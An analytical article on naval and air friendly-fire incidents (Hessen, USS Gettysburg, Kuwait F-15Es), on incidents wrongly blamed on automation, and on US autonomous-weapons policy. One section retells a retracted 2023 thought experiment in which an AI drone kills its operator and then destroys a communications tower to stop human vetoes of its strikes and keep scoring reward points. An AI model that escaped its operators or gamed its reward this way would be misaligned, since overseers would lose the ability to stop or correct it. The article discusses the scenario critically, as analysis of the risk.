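The *Hessen* had just joined Aspides, the European Union's naval mission, when it detected a slow unmanned aircraft it could not identify. The aircraft was an MQ-9 Reaper, a large US Air Force drone, flying with its IFF transponder switched off. Navy Times' *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (2024) reports that the crew asked nearby allies about the drone before firing. A German parliamentary briefing, quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire*, adds that the crew had tried to call the aircraft without an answer. The crew then fired two long-range SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles, and both missed.

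US officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drone was undamaged and continued its mission (*German Navy Mistakenly Fires Missiles at USAF MQ-9 Over Red Sea*). They dated the incident to 27 February, while German accounts put it one to three days earlier.

The parliamentary briefing blamed the miss on a technical error in one of the ship's radars. The German magazine Spiegel instead reported that both missiles had failed, according to TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*. When the *Hessen* engaged a Houthi drone soon afterwards, it probably first used a different missile, the shorter-range ESSM, which also missed, and the crew had to shoot the drone down with the ship's gun. Two types of missile are unlikely to have failed separately within days of each other, so the radar is the more likely cause. marineforum also points out that the SM-2 was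 designed to hit fast targets heading for the ship, whereas the Reaper was flying slowly past it.

The German navy quickly corrected the radar error that had saved the drone and adapted the fire-control algorithms for both missiles. These changes made the *Hessen* better at hitting whatever its crew fired at, but did not improve its ability to tell friends from enemies.

German leaders saw nothing else to fix. The head of the navy, Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, called the engagement "textbook", according to DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024). Defence Minister Boris Pistorius said the crew had acted within the rules of engagement. The crew had indeed made every check that procedure required, but the Tornado shootdown in 2003 had shown that rules can be inadequate even when a crew follows them.

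Coordination was the obvious weakness. marineforum suggests that the Americans the *Hessen* asked may not have known about the drone, and that US ships do not always share their data-link picture with allies outside a small intelligence partnership. A US official said the drone was flying for Prosperity Guardian, the US-led mission to protect shipping in the same waters, but Spiegel reported that it belonged to a separate counter-terrorism operation. If Spiegel is right, asking the neighbouring ships was a poor check, since they had no reason to know about the drone.

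US Central Command said it was working with the European Union to investigate the incident and keep their aircraft and ships safely apart. Neither appears to have published what they agreed. The incident also created less pressure to act than a shot at a crewed aircraft would have, since the worst outcome would have been losing a drone.

### Seven days together out of 45

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* strike group, made up of the aircraft carrier, its aircraft and its escorts. Most of what is public about the shootdown comes from a 152-page Navy investigation, released with heavy redactions in December 2025. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* give the fullest accounts of it.

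The cruiser had little recent practice with the aircraft it was supposed to protect. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had returned to the Red Sea three days before it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a joint exercise before the deployment shrank from a planned ten days to two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. An official in the strike group complained to investigators that the units had no time to try things out together, find what failed and try again.

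On the evening of 21 December 2024, the *Truman* launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The *Gettysburg* had not helped plan them, and sailors in its combat information center did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. The strike group then reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors to voice concern.

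As the jets came back to land, almost every means of recognising them was broken, weakened or out of date:

| Means of recognising the jets | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | The ship's equipment had failed on and off for weeks, sometimes showing old replies or not matching replies to radar tracks |
| Link 16, a data link over which friendly aircraft report their positions | It had dropped out repeatedly for weeks, including for about three hours that evening, and the ship had trouble with the position reports |
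| The cruiser's main radar | The crew had to reduce its coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches |
| The E-2D, a radar aircraft overhead | Its radar had problems |
| The air defence plan | The air defence commander had not fully approved it, and some units had not received it |
| The sailors on watch | The shift was changing, and some sailors on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed |

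The ship's system showed the returning jets as "unknown" instead of friendly. That should have prompted more checks, but the sailors on duty did not know their IFF was not working. Information about the failures had not travelled properly up the chain of command. Fatigue may have made things worse, since some sailors had been on duty for more than nine hours, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025).

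The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with its own account of the IFF and radar malfunctions, and the investigators listed the IFF and data-link faults among the circumstances behind the captain's decision.

### Two missiles and an abort

At 11:25 p.m. GMT, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the *Gettysburg* launched an SM-2 at an F/A-18F that was approaching the carrier. The jet, serving as a tanker, had just refuelled another F/A-18. Its two crew members watched the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone, until it changed course towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both.

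Ninety-two seconds after the first shot, the *Gettysburg* fired at the jet that the tanker had refuelled, according to WHRO. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept one hand on the ejection handle. "Give it one more second," he told his weapons officer. They saw the missile's motor burn out, felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, and watched it explode in the water. The cruiser then targeted a third friendly aircraft, but somebody on board yelled "abort" and the crew did not fire.

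*Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) instead reports that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact. Both versions could be partly true if the crew sent an abort command very late. The difference matters because it determines whether two people survived through human supervision or luck. The aircrew's account is more detailed and came from people who watched the missile go past, so luck is the better explanation. With the third aircraft, a person clearly did intervene in time.

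The strike group's staff learned at 11:25 that something was wrong. A military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the staff had taken for an enemy missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer who should have acted on such reports, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, others did call for a ceasefire, but people ignored the calls or did not hear them.

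Only the first minute and a half of the five-minute delay could have made a difference to the second jet. The rest endangered the third aircraft and any others still in the air. Investigators nevertheless thought that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also concluded that sailors across the group had enough time and information to prevent the incident, but failed to give the captain "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. Similarly, a sailor on the *Vincennes* recognised the airliner in 1988, but nobody pressed the point.

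### What the crew inferred from silence

Both cruisers carried Aegis, but the *Vincennes* crew had misread or ignored correct data from the system, while on the *Gettysburg* important data was missing or wrong. The investigators still held the *Gettysburg*'s captain responsible, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything available to him. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation.

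Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, but no published account shows that a computer classified the jets as missiles. Aegis displayed them as unknown, and the crew "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles". The published record therefore suggests that people made the hostile identification, although the redacted passages may describe a misleading output from the computer.

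The crew's mistake was to treat the lack of a friendly signal as evidence, when a broken IFF would have produced the same silence. Suppose that a crew gives an approaching object a 10 percent chance of being hostile. Suppose also that a working IFF fails to get a reply from 2 percent of friendly aircraft and never gets one from an enemy. If no reply comes, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the object is hostile at

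0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

If the IFF isn't working, friendly aircraft never seem to reply either, so the 0.02 becomes 1 and the chance stays at 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but a crew that wrongly believes its IFF works could reason sensibly and still reach a disastrous answer. The same arithmetic applies to the *Hessen*, because a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile where allied drones may fly with their transponders off.

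Requiring a person to approve the shot gave little protection in these conditions, because the captain depended on the same faulty picture as the machine. He needed evidence from elsewhere to check it independently, such as the carrier's landing schedule or a radio call to the pilots. The investigators thought that the strike group had such evidence but that nobody brought it to him effectively.

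The approval step still helped, because the system waited for a decision before each launch, which let someone stop the third shot. An automatic mode might have fired at all three aircraft within seconds, or at none if its rules had required more than an unidentified track. The public accounts don't give the cruiser's Aegis settings, so it is impossible to say whether automation would have done worse than the crew.

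### Repairs, retraining and a change of captain

By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting software faults in Aegis, and the repairs were still under way. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives under the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships, and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure future training includes lessons from mishaps. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised sending the report to dozens of commands.

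In the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, a senior Navy official said measures against individuals ranged from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification to proceedings under military law. The Navy would not say which measures each person received.

Hodges left the *Gettysburg* in January 2025. Seck and TWZ both write that the Navy relieved him, but the Navy also uses "relieve" for a routine handover between captains. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) says that the *Truman*'s captain, whose ship hit a merchant vessel in February 2025, lost his post because of a "loss of confidence". It gives no such explanation for Hodges. His departure may well have been a punishment, but it is weak evidence of how the Navy judged the incident.

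There is no public sign, in the official statement or in press accounts of the investigation, that the Navy restricted any automatic function of Aegis. The redactions could conceal a restriction, but the Navy had little reason to restrict a mode that, as far as is publicly known, had not fired. It also does not appear to have taken engagement authority away from ships' captains, even though the investigators concluded that an admiral should have overruled one.

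The US Air Force's restriction of Patriot in 2003 is not a close parallel, because it limited another service's weapon when the missile threat was fading. In 2024 the cruiser and the fighters belonged to the same service. The Houthi threat also continued, and a captain waiting for permission to fire could have lost his ship. Four months after the shootdown, the *Truman* had to turn sharply to avoid a ballistic missile.

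### Did the shootdown cause the repairs?

The Navy was already changing Aegis before the *Gettysburg* fired. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reported in March that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had fielded software updates for destroyers fighting in the Red Sea. Some of the later $55 million may have paid for work the Navy would have done anyway.

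The IFF repair is easier to connect to the shootdown because Navy officials cited the incident when they explained the repair. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had already identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the *Gettysburg* share tracks and identifications with other units. Seck writes that the strike group left the repeated IFF failures essentially unaddressed. The Navy knew of the fault before it had hurt anyone, but made the urgent, fleetwide repair only after losing a fighter.

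Because the near miss happened within two minutes of the shootdown, it is impossible to tell how much it added to the response. Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the aircraft the cruiser had shot down. Some details later appeared on social media without permission. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no one held to account and nothing done to prevent a repeat. Their impression could have been wrong, as the Navy may have started classified repairs they did not know about. But their reaction resembles pilots' distrust of Patriot in 2003, and it is another sign that the people a weapon endangers judge it more harshly than the people who command it.

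Treating the shootdown as a defect to repair was reasonable. Working IFF and data links would probably have shown the jets as friendly, and better training might have led someone to challenge the captain sooner. But two weaknesses are harder to fix this way. The sailors did not know that their IFF had failed, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the new software warns a crew when that happens. Training initiatives also cannot give a cruiser more time with its carrier unless commanders change the ships' schedules. A senior official acknowledged to reporters that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

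Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander responsible for the strike group at the time, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up from the group's equipment faults and lack of proficiency. His admission is more useful than a verdict on one captain because it concerns a decision that someone could have made calmly, before any missile was in the air.

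The results of these changes are not yet visible. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*, reported in October 2026 that the Navy's most serious aircraft and ship mishaps had reached a ten-year high. The total covers many kinds of accident, so it is weak evidence about friendly fire, but it does not suggest that the Navy as a whole had become safer since the *Truman*'s deployment.

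### What the US Navy could have learned from the *Hessen*

None of the investigation's published findings mentions the *Hessen*. A Business Insider journalist pointed out the similarity between the two incidents. The remedies of February 2024 would not have helped the *Gettysburg*, which fired on aircraft from its own strike group. Germany had corrected a radar so that its missiles would hit, and Central Command had promised to coordinate better with a European mission.

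A crew that receives no identification signal from an aircraft should find out whether a friendly aircraft could also appear silent before treating it as hostile. This more general lesson would have applied to both ships. The *Hessen*'s crew needed to ask whether allied drones flew without transponders, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew needed to ask whether the ship's own IFF was working. But Germany had publicly described its crew's procedure as sound and the fault as technical, so other navies reading that account would have had little reason to change how they identified aircraft.

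This is a weak test of whether forces learn from each other. The US Navy may have studied the *Hessen* incident in secret, and any shootdowns it avoided as a result would have left no public trace. The Navy had also been fighting in the Red Sea for months before the *Hessen* arrived, so American officers may have thought they had more to teach the Germans than to learn from them. The *Gettysburg* case at least shows that targeting an American aircraft by mistake in the same waters ten months earlier was not enough to prevent a more dangerous close call.

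## Incidents blamed on automation before the cause was known

The US Navy published its findings on the *Gettysburg* almost a year after the shootdown. Commanders, politicians and journalists seldom wait that long to explain an accident, and their first explanation may be wrong. A leader who restricts a weapon because of a false report has still reacted to what looked like a close call, so such cases can be evidence about willingness to grant autonomy, but not about how often automated weapons fail. In four well-known cases, early or popular accounts said automation played a role that later accounts did not support.

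### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran. After US CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", early rumours pointed to a ground-based system such as Patriot, according to Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*. But a country's air defences also include the fighters that patrol its airspace, and CENTCOM did not specify whether a fighter or a ground-based system had fired.

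The Patriot theory was in doubt within a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that on 3 March people familiar with the incident said ground fire was no longer the leading explanation and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted fighter. The Wall Street Journal quoted a US official who said that a single F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. Another official said that several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) summarises that report and adds in support that the F-15E has no sensor that warns of heat-seeking missiles, which would explain why one of the jets was flying straight and level when it exploded.

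Other physical evidence also fits this account. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. A video of the incident, which Newdick considers probably genuine but unconfirmed, shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E.

Some commentators blamed Patriot anyway. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentioned the Wall Street Journal's report but claimed that "the general consensus" pointed to a Patriot missile. It linked the loss to a dispute between Defense Secretary Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons, though it conceded that the cause might be software, human error or both. We Are The Mighty's *How Kuwait’s air defenses downed three American F-15 Strike Eagles* blamed Kuwaiti missile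 batteries in a "hair-trigger posture".

No investigation has published a cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire, names no shooter and warns that its count may change as attributions change. The service could not have determined the cause itself, because it works from open sources and, as Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) notes, cannot see classified damage assessments. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in September on some of the war's equipment losses, but only those between April and June. That same month, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information had still not fully explained the misidentification.

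The evidence that the F/A-18 was responsible is nevertheless strong, and there is no comparable evidence for Patriot. Two news organisations heard the same account from officials or other insiders, and the damage and the video support it. By June, the military journalist Sean Naylor was stating it as fact in *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026).

The pilot's reason for firing is much less clear. A wrong code or a broken IFF could have left the F-15Es unidentified, but Western procedure then calls for a visual check, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft at close range. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch might explain one loss but not three. He wondered whether a ground controller had convinced the pilot that the F-15Es were hostile, though he found even that barely plausible.

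Three masked pilots said on Iranian state television in June that they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack a US base and that their intrusion had caused the confusion, according to Janes. They had an obvious interest in taking credit for the loss of three American jets. They also dated their raid to the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third.

Kuwait's military said only that "joint technical measures were taken". These could have concerned IFF codes, data links or the routes that friendly aircraft fly. There is no public sign that either country restricted Patriot's automatic mode. If they had done so because of the first rumours, they would have weakened Kuwait's missile defence during an Iranian bombardment without fixing the likely cause.

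Abraham's *Iran war* still used the original wording on 7 December 2026, despite the later evidence. It attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defences", which is accurate but invites the same misreading as it did in March.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. Either a fire-control computer or the crew can aim the Swiss-designed gun. An army spokesman told the press that the gun, "which is computerised", had apparently jammed and then fired uncontrollably.

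The spokesman also said that the army assumed a mechanical problem, but press coverage focused more on the computer. The South African technology site ITWeb asked whether software had killed the soldiers, and Wired magazine called the weapon a "robot cannon" in a headline. The suspicion was reasonable at the time, because a software fault could make a gun that can aim itself by computer swing towards its own side, and nobody outside the inquiry had evidence to rule one out.

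The official inquiry later reported a mechanical failure. South African commanders had good reason to distrust the gun until engineers had examined it, but a mechanical fault can also make an ordinary gun fire in the wrong direction. A commander cannot judge from such a fault whether to trust a computer to choose targets. The remedy is better parts and inspections, and switching the gun from automatic to manual aiming would not necessarily have helped.

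The correction was less widely reported than the initial suspicion. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009), an early book on how to build ethical constraints into machines, cites the accident as a warning about a "semiautonomous robotic cannon", but mentions that early reports conflicted over whether software or hardware was at fault. Writers who repeat the example without that qualification present it as an established fact that a computer killed nine people.

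### The robots that stayed in Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. Each was a small tracked robot with a machine gun, and a soldier steered it and aimed and fired the gun by remote control. The robots did not choose targets, so they had less autonomy than Patriot in semiautomatic mode.

In April 2008, Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of its ground-force programmes, told a robotics conference that a SWORDS gun had started moving when nobody intended it to. Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq, and other outlets combined the two claims into a story about robots turning their guns on American troops. If that story had been true, it would have been nearly ideal evidence that close calls make armies more cautious, because nobody was hurt and the Army had apparently withdrawn the weapon at once.

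Popular Mechanics soon corrected its report that the robots had been withdrawn from Iraq, where they were still present. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said the unintended movements had happened during testing, before the Army certified the robots as safe to deploy. It attributed one to a loose wire and another to a broken solder joint, and the third occurred during a long stress test on a slope. Foster-Miller had a commercial interest in this account, but it gave specific causes.

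Fahey's remarks still show how one official thought about accidents. He warned that after something really bad happens, it can take 10 or 20 years before anyone tries the technology again. He was therefore cautious about armed robots before they had hurt anybody, much like the Pentagon leaders who had declined to field the LOCAAS loitering weapon. He partly feared the reaction to an accident, which gives officials a reason to hold back a weapon even if they privately think it is safe.

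### A drone that attacked nobody

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each attack. By his account, the operator sometimes refused and the drone lost points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

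The society published a summary of the talk, and newspapers around the world reported that a military drone had killed its operator in a test. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a "thought experiment" that the Air Force had never tested, although he considered the outcome plausible.

A commander could learn from his reasoning even if nobody ran the simulation. If a system's score rises only when it destroys targets, and a person can stop it from doing so, then removing that person raises the score unless the designers penalise that too. If they penalise only one way of escaping the person's control, the system can still use another, which is why it attacks the communications tower in his scenario. But the argument shows only that a badly chosen reward could produce such behaviour. It doesn't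 show that a real weapon would have that reward or be able to carry out the plan.

Nobody appears to have changed a weapon or a rule because of the story. Hamilton was already warning against relying too heavily on AI when he told it, and his caution cannot have come from an incident that never happened. The denial did little to stop others from using the story as a warning, since people who find the original headline years later have no particular reason to look for the correction.

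### How false cases distort the count

A few incidents wrongly blamed on automation can greatly distort a small total. Adding the three F-15Es to the two aircraft Patriot shot down in 2003 would raise the count to five. Adding Lohatla to the Patriot shootdowns in a list of deaths from automated air defences would raise the toll from three to 12, although a mechanical fault caused nine of those deaths.

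Part of the difficulty is that "automation" can refer to quite different failures. A computer may select the wrong target, a machine may break, or a person may misuse equipment that works. The US directive on autonomy counts many homing missiles as semiautonomous weapons because they steer themselves to a target that a human has selected. The missiles over Kuwait were semiautonomous by that definition, but they apparently hit the aircraft that the pilot had chosen. To help decide how much autonomy to grant, an analyst needs to record who or what identified the target, who authorised the shot, and whether the weapon then did what its user intended, marking anything nobody knows as "unknown".

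In the most recent case, on 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The command has not explained how the mistake happened. According to Abraham, the Pentagon is also replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The change will make it harder to compare incidents across years, and the new term does not indicate whether a person or a computer did the targeting.

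### Machine errors recorded as human ones

The opposite mistake, blaming a person for an automated system's failure, is harder to detect because it tends to appear in official findings instead of early headlines. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes this blame despite having had little control over the system a "moral crumple zone". The operator protects the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

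The Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 may be an example. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, although the computer had supplied the false missile track. He may have had time to abort the interceptor, as the board said, but recording the shootdown only as operator error would leave out the false track that made an abort necessary.

Institutions have incentives to record accidents in this way. Retraining or punishing one officer is quicker than redesigning software that hundreds of crews use, and it does not call past purchases into question. Operator error can also be easier to investigate, because a board can ask a sailor why he misread a display but may need specialist engineers and the manufacturer's cooperation to find out why the display was confusing. Fogarty's *Vincennes* report, for instance, left out the company that built Aegis.

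The Kuwait shootdowns could still be wrongly recorded as pilot error alone. The F/A-18's IFF equipment queries aircraft automatically, and ground controllers depend on radar and computer displays to direct fighters. If one of those systems wrongly marked the F-15Es as hostile, that error would be part of the cause, though it would not excuse the pilot, who was apparently close enough to see what he was shooting at.

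Both kinds of error do harm, even when they cancel out in the total. Suppose a list of 20 incidents attributed to automation includes four that had other causes and omits four machine errors recorded as human mistakes. The total would be correct, but a fifth of the lessons drawn from the list would concern the wrong problem, and nobody would be repairing the four omitted faults. Press reports probably err more often towards blaming the machine, and official inquiries towards blaming the crew, so a commander's view of automated weapons may depend partly on which he reads.

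## US policy on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 and the Department of Defense revised in January 2023. Its stated aim is to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were engagements of this kind, but the directive names no past incident, and it exempts weapons like Patriot from its strictest review. It also does not ban autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*).

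### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A captain who decides when to put a Phalanx gun in automatic mode could therefore satisfy the rule without anyone approving each burst.

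Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, told Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the directive governs how the military develops and fields weapons. Separate rules on the use of force, based on the laws of war, determine what a commander must judge before a particular attack.

The testing rules require a weapon to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask the operator for more input. Operators must be able to see the weapon's status and know which steps it will take by itself. Engineers must test the weapon again after software changes, and the military service that owns it must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for further tests.

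Some of these rules might have helped in 2003. The Patriot tactical director apparently did not realise that readying a launcher would let the computer fire, and clear controls should prevent that kind of confusion. If the defence analyst John Pike is right that the Army had never planned to place so many batteries so close together, a requirement to retest when conditions change might have exposed the false missile tracks.

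The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level. It adds that a weapon that never fired would not meet this definition. Leaders still have to weigh a wrong shot against a missed threat, as Israeli officers did when they made Iron Dome more sensitive in 2018.

### Which weapons need senior approval

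Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Whether a weapon needs these reviews depends on how the military intends to use it:

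| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semiautonomous weapon with no mode intended for autonomous use | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or mass attacks, and targets only equipment | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles, and targets only equipment | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming | No |
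| Any other autonomous weapon, unless an earlier approval covers it | Yes |

The exemption for defending bases and ships appears to cover Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis when they fire automatically at incoming missiles. The exemption is understandable, because missiles leave little time to respond and the armed forces have decades of experience with these systems, though that experience includes accidents. In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer had reported an incoming missile, so the exemption covers the kind of defence that went wrong in those cases. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing, training and legal requirements.

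Whether a weapon counts as semiautonomous also depends heavily on how the military says it will use it. Tan points out that some weapons able to act autonomously enter service as semiautonomous only because doctrine keeps a person in charge of selecting targets. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved role without permission, but that restriction works only if they obey it.

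Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The services may have been too cautious to propose a fully autonomous weapon or may have kept their designs within the exemptions. In October 2023 the department declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons it had reviewed.

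The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces legislation that requires the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers. The notices would at least show lawmakers how often the deputy secretary waives the review.

### Did Patriot prompt the policy?

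Patriot's role in the directive lies somewhere between prompting it and merely illustrating it. An incident prompts a rule if officials would otherwise have written the rule later or not at all, rather than just using the incident to explain a rule they would have written anyway.

The best evidence of a link is an exchange of letters in Armed Forces Journal. In the summer of 2010 the magazine published "Robot revolution", an article on armed robots. Paul Scharre, who later led the working group that drafted the directive, replied that November in a letter headed "Appropriate autonomy", in which he mentioned "inappropriate engagements" by existing weapons. Hawley responded in February 2011 that the Patriot shootdowns were among them, and agreed with Scharre that "adequate safeguards" would be a significant challenge.

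Scharre, one of the directive's main drafters, was therefore thinking about accidents like the Patriot shootdowns two years before Carter signed it. He also already favoured the word "appropriate", which became the directive's standard for human judgement, although the word is too common to prove much. The letters do not show why Carter approved the policy. Scharre's book and papers discuss Patriot at length, but he wrote them years later, when the shootdowns were useful examples for explaining the risks to readers.

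Other evidence suggests that Patriot was not the main cause of the directive. The Air Force restricted Patriot during the war, but the directive came more than nine years after the second shootdown. The magazine exchange began with an article about future armed robots, so new technology probably did more to put the subject on the agenda. The directive also listed possible causes of failure that had played no part in the 2003 shootdowns. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012 that the list included cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, along with the human error and software faults that had contributed to the shootdowns.

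The exemption for automatic missile defences also suggests that the Patriot shootdowns were not the main reason for the policy. The drafters probably drew on the shootdowns to imagine what could go wrong with newer weapons, but regarded the older ones as established practice.

Hall (2017), a Joint Staff analyst, later connected the record to the need for rules more directly. He wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the track record of automatic defences such as Phalanx "suggests that safeguards are required" to reduce the risk of fratricide, civilian casualties and unintended escalation. But he was defending an existing policy, and he did not cite a particular accident in making this point.

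According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the directive was revised in 2023 because of advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and the core of the policy stayed the same. Officials did not cite accidents as the reason for this revision either. Before the revision, Horowitz observed that the old text predated the department's AI centre and its ethical principles for AI. The new version refers to those principles and sets up a working group to support the senior reviews.

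### The unfinished rewrite of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, a 5 June 2026 order to speed up military use of AI, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the annual review is meant to keep the policy in step with AI's capabilities.

The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. A classified or unpublished revision is possible.

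Meanwhile the department has moved ahead with its plans to use autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. The command is supposed to bring together and strengthen military drone operations. On 30 November, according to Vincent, the leaders of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt issued a memo setting near-term deadlines for the command.

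These plans show that defense leaders still sought more autonomy in weapons after the *Gettysburg* shot down a fighter in 2024 and three more were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026. But they had no strong reason to see those losses as evidence against autonomy, since people apparently decided to fire in every case.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill, finished on 10 June, urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies but would also write the directive's review process into law. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The bill would forbid the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

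The proposal most relevant to close calls is a central database of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units reported honestly, analysts could compare errors that killed nobody with errors that did, and work out how often crews catch a computer's mistakes. But a unit that expects punishment might not report, and the database alone would not require anyone to repair a weapon.

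The committee also gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that these weapons work as expected. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. Testers who found poor training on the Army's Patriot system in 2006 could report it but could not make anyone fix it, and an office with far less money might not find such problems at all.

The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The text is dated 8 December, when the bill had not yet become law.

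### The dispute with Anthropic

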